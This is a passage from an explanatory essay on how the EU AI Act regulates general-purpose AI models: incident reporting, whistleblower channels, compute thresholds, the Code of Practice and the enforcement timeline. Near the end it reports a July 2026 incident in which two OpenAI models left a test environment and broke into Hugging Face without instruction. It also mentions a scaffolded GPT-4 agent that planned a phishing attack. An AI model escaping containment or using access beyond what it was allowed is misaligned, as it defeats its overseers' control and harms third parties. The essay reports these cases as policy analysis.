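The finished Act requires neither. The closest duty is in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A hand patch could appear in such a report, but only after a serious incident, and the public would not normally see the report. Companies that follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, publish summaries of their safety work where necessary to deal with systemic risk.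 They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards.

### Incident reports

The Parliament's draft required companies to report serious incidents, such as a death, a breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. Boine and Rolnick wanted to widen this in three ways:

- **Victims could file reports.** A report to the national authority would open an investigation.
- **Reports would cover all criminal use and all harm to society.** AI can change a society through small effects on very many people, none of whom has a serious incident to report.
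- **The whole database would be public.** Researchers could look for patterns, and companies would have another reason to make their systems safe.

Requiring companies to report all criminal use and all harm to society would be difficult in practice. A company often cannot tell that an email written with its model is part of a fraud, and looking for every such case would mean monitoring its users closely. Polarisation doesn't occur at a specific time and place that a company could report. Surveys and research might be better than incident reports for studying such harms.

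Boine and Rolnick compare the public database to aviation reporting. The comparison is helpful, but NASA, which runs a reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers, removes identifying details before it publishes their reports. Without that protection, people might report less.

The finished Act gives victims a limited right to complain. Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act to complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but need not open an investigation. The Parliament's text of June 2023 already contained a right to complain, so the idea did not originate with the paper. For general-purpose models, Article 89 gives only downstream providers, the companies that build the models into their own systems, a specific right to complain to the AI Office.

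The Act did not adopt the wider definition of an incident. Its definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A crime counts if it leads to one of these, but there is no separate category for crime or for harm to society. The Parliament's text also covered incidents that "might have led" to such harm, but the final text does not.

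Providers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk have had a separate reporting duty since 2 August 2025. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form for high-risk systems. But the reports go to the authorities, which have a duty of confidentiality, and the Act does not set up a public database of incidents.

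### A channel for whistleblowers

Boine and Rolnick also wanted the national authorities and the AI Office to take reports from people in the industry who knew of risky systems going on sale. A 2019 EU directive already protected people who report breaches of EU law, but Boine and Rolnick thought it mostly promoted reporting channels inside companies. This is a little unfair, because the directive also allows people to report directly to a public authority. They were right, though, that someone at the authority has to be ready to receive the report.

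This proposal has come closest to being put into practice. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the final Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches to it directly and anonymously. The Parliament had already included the protection in its June 2023 text, and there is no evidence that the paper led to the tool.

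The findings in Beri (2026), *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, suggest that whistleblower programmes work better if they pay rewards, protect whistleblowers, accept anonymous reports, have enough staff and money, and advise people who are thinking of coming forward. The EU offers protection and anonymity, but the directive does not provide for rewards. Its protection may also be of limited use to an engineer in California whose employer fires her.

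### What changed in the 2025 recommendations

In the revised chapter, Boine keeps the public disclosure of hand patches and the public incident database but drops the whistleblower channel without saying why. She also makes the case for disclosure more central. She argues that checks before release are bound to miss some harms because nobody can predict everything a general-purpose system will do, so companies should regularly disclose what goes wrong afterwards.

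More broadly, Boine and Rolnick want the law to regulate whole systems, not just the models inside them. A system includes the interface, the other software around the model, and the way people use it. They call for risk assessments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system do harm) for all general-purpose systems, including those built on smaller models.

Boine hopes the Commission will use its powers under Articles 51 and 97 to bring all these systems into the systemic-risk category. Article 51 lets the Commission change the thresholds for classifying models, but extending the category from models to systems would probably take a new law.

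## Did the finished AI Act solve the problem?

The finished Act solves part of the problem. Developers of general-purpose models now have duties that apply regardless of how the model is used. But anyone who uses such a model for a high-risk purpose must still meet requirements designed for single-purpose software. Many everyday systems, such as companion chatbots, are subject to few safety requirements under either set of rules.

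### The Council's three attempts

The Council first proposed an exemption in November 2021. A company could sell or release a general-purpose system, open-source or not, without any duties, and anyone who then used it for a high-risk purpose would count as its provider. Boine and Rolnick object that the Council still assumed danger comes only from the setting in which people use a system. The exemption would have left people unprotected against most of the harms the paper lists.

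In May 2022, under the French presidency, the Council reversed its position. If people might use a general-purpose system in high-risk settings, its provider would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data and documentation. Providers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions would be exempt.

The Council's final text, settled by late 2022, kept some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later how they should apply, after a consultation and an impact assessment. It also kept the opt-out, in a stricter form that Boine and Rolnick do not mention. A provider had to exclude high-risk uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. A company that knew benefits offices were using its chatbot on claims could not have opted out by banning that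 use in its terms.

Ministers adopted this text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Boine and Rolnick wrongly date the adoption to five days before the release, but this barely affects their point because the governments had finished drafting the text before ChatGPT came out.

### The Parliament's duties for foundation models

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted separate duties for every foundation model, whatever its use. It also added systems meant to influence elections to the high-risk list, where they remain. Boine and Rolnick call the Parliament's text a significant improvement but have three main objections to it.

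The first is about the Parliament's proposal that foundation models have "appropriate levels" of predictability throughout their life. Boine and Rolnick reply that nobody can make such a model predictable, because nobody can try every input in every context, researchers do not understand how the model arrives at its outputs, and companies keep retraining it. They are right about complete predictability, but the duty to reach "appropriate levels" was vague, not impossible. A developer can measure how often a model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request, and a regulator could decide that 99% is too low.

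Boine and Rolnick also argue that tests go out of date. A result holds for one task in one context, and they write that it will probably be outdated the next day. That is an exaggeration, since a model does not change until its developer updates it. But the software and tools around it can change much faster, so a single test before release isn't enough.

Boine and Rolnick's objection to self-assessment is more original. Under the Parliament's text, companies would describe the risks of their own models, but companies disagree about those risks. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of catastrophe while Meta played down the danger. Boine and Rolnick predict that a company reporting more risk would reach the market later, so the rules would favour companies that reported less. The Parliament did not require official approval before release, so a frank report would not in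 itself have delayed a model. But a company that admitted to a risk would have had to reduce it or explain why it could not, which takes time and money.

### A second set of rules

The final Act keeps the Parliament's idea of regulating the model directly. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones, including most of the safety duties, for the most powerful models, those with systemic risk.

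| Parliament's duty for foundation models (June 2023) | Finished Act |
|---|---|
| Reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Assess and reduce systemic risks, for models with systemic risk only |
| Check training data for bias and unsuitable sources | Describe any such checks in the documentation |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity | Evaluate and secure the model, for models with systemic risk only |
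| Reduce energy use | Document energy use |
| Write documentation for companies that build on the model | Kept, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Run a quality management system | Dropped |
| Register the model in an EU database | Notify the Commission, for models with systemic risk only |
| Summarise copyrighted training data (generative models only) | Summarise all training content, for every general-purpose model |

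The European Commission says these rules apply to a model "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use". This answers the first half of the paper's impossibility argument. A developer can document how it trained a model, or test whether the model helps people make a biological weapon, without knowing that a town will later use it for benefit claims.

Boine notices a remnant of the old approach in the requirement that documentation for companies building on a model describe the tasks the model is "intended to perform". But the developer's duties do not depend on this description, so the developer cannot escape them by naming a harmless purpose.

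The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In March 2025 the Commission estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk, taking into account its abilities, its number of users and the tools it can operate.

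In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. As a rough test, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count, however much computation its training took. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

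### When the user becomes the provider

The use-based rules still apply to systems built on these models. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, and the Act expressly applies this rule to general-purpose systems. Boine gives the example of a schoolteacher who starts using a language model to evaluate pupils. She says the teacher would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to technical documentation, and calls this highly unrealistic.

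In this example, the duties would probably fall on the school rather than the teacher, who works under its authority. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, so using a chatbot to check spelling would probably not create these duties. But if the school lets the chatbot decide the marks, Boine is right, and the school would have the duties of a software manufacturer.

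The finished Act gives such users more help than the 2021 draft did. If the town with the benefit claims builds its own claims tool on a company's model, the company must give it documentation on how the model works, its limits, and the type and source of the data used to build it. The town still does not get the data itself.

If the town starts using a finished chatbot on claims, the chatbot's provider must cooperate, share information and give reasonable technical access. But the provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The final Act therefore keeps the Council's opt-out in this case, but drops the good-faith condition. The provider still has its duties for the underlying model, but it can leave the town to meet the high-risk requirements alone.

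### Boine's verdict in 2025

In the revised article, Boine describes the new rules as "shoehorning" general-purpose models into the Act. She argues that this creates two parallel regimes, one that covers listed high-risk uses and another that puts substantial safety duties only on the most heavily trained models. Many office assistants, creative tools and AI companions fall under neither. She concludes that the Act "is in some senses obsolete even before it has come into effect".

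The gap is real, but some of the Act's rules still apply. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people cover any system. Boine argues elsewhere in the thesis that the companion app Replika breaks these bans. But a ban only helps once somebody has shown that a product breaks it, whereas the safety duties would make a company look for problems beforehand. In the EU, a company can sell an AI companion built on a smaller model without any general duty under the Act to test whether it encourages suicidal users.

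Boine writes that the gap arose because lawmakers covered the kinds of tool that had already caused scandals, then the highly capable models that people who worried about existential risk considered dangerous, and left out everything in between. She cites no documents for this. Her account may rest partly on her think-tank work on the Act, and is best treated as an insider's interpretation.

### Is computation a good measure of risk?

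The threshold assumes that more computation makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Boine largely accepts the second assumption, because more capable systems can take more kinds of action, people are likely to supervise them less, and criminals can do more with them. She mainly objects that computation is a poor measure of capability, so the threshold misses systems it should catch.

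One of her arguments doesn't work. She says that developers can also make a model more capable by adding parameters or training data. But both of these raise the amount of computation, as a common rule of thumb shows:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens would put the model well over it.

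Her point about better algorithms is much stronger. She mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

Boine also warns that developers could combine several smaller models, or add "scaffolding", software that breaks a task into steps, stores results and gives the model tools. She describes an experiment in which researchers built scaffolding around GPT-4 and the resulting agent planned and carried out a phishing attack. The experiment shows how much scaffolding can add, but it isn't an example of a system escaping the threshold, because GPT-4 was above it, as Boine acknowledges in a footnote.

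The Commission recognises the same weakness. It says a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk because of scaffolding or a large number of users, and it can designate such a model. The law can therefore cover DeepSeek's V3, but only if the Commission monitors models below the threshold and is willing to designate them.

### The code of practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to meet their duties. Developers may also show compliance in other ways. Boine counted 26 early signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Meta refused to sign.

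For models with systemic risk, the code addresses much of what Boine and Rolnick criticised in 2023. Developers who sign it must use open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour, repeat lighter evaluations during the model's life, and monitor what happens after release. These requirements are sensible because tests go out of date and nobody can fully predict what these models will do.

Self-assessment remains the weakest part. The code often calls for outside evaluators, but the developer still writes the risk assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The code also calls for the developer to divide responsibility for risk among its own staff. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring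 that this management works. Clear roles make it harder for a company to ignore a warning, but the people in those roles may still all be its employees.

### What applies in late 2026

The rules for models, which lawmakers added late, are now in force, while the high-risk rules at the centre of the original proposal are not. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to both. The EU kept the model rules on schedule and used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the high-risk rules.

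| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as benefit claims | 2 December 2027 |
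| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are supposed to define "appropriate" accuracy or data for companies. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models. Because of the delay, schools and town halls have no high-risk duties until December 2027, so the paper's prediction that they will be unable to comply is still untested.

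The new ban addresses pornographic deepfakes, one of the harms in Boine and Rolnick's table. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban as the ninth prohibited practice. Lawmakers named the harm directly, so they did not need to classify the image generator by its purpose or its training computation.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

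The use-based rules depend more on national authorities, which many governments have been slow to set up. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. Only eight had done so by March 2026, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Has the Act adapted, or do gaps remain?

The more favourable reading is that the EU noticed the problem and fixed it before the law took effect. The Parliament's briefing describes a law that regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes, and the code of practice can change faster than the Act. This reading is largely right for the most powerful models, because their developers have safety duties that the 2021 draft did not contain, and a regulator can enforce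 them.

In Boine's reading, lawmakers added a new part to the Act without changing its foundation, so she calls for risk assessments of all general-purpose systems. Her reading fits smaller models better than larger ones, and it also fits AI agents.

Agents make the problem of intended purpose harder. Suppose a manager asks a general office agent to clear an inbox, and the agent finds job applications and ranks them. Screening applicants is a high-risk use, but the developer did not intend it and the manager did not ask for it. Article 25 treats anyone who changes a system's purpose as its provider, but it is hard to say who changed it here.

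An incident in July 2026 also tested the rules for models. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce it, and a break-in that begins in a company's own tests may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The case gives some support to both readings. The code lists loss of control over a model among the risks for developers to assess, but the rules did not ensure that the EU heard about the incident before the public did.

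Specialised biological models may fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the guidelines' figure for a general-purpose model. But it fails the rest of the guidelines' test because it generates proteins instead of language, images or video. The Commission's first example of systemic risk is a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. If ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, however, the Commission cannot designate it as one with systemic risk, no matter how dangerous a later version might be.
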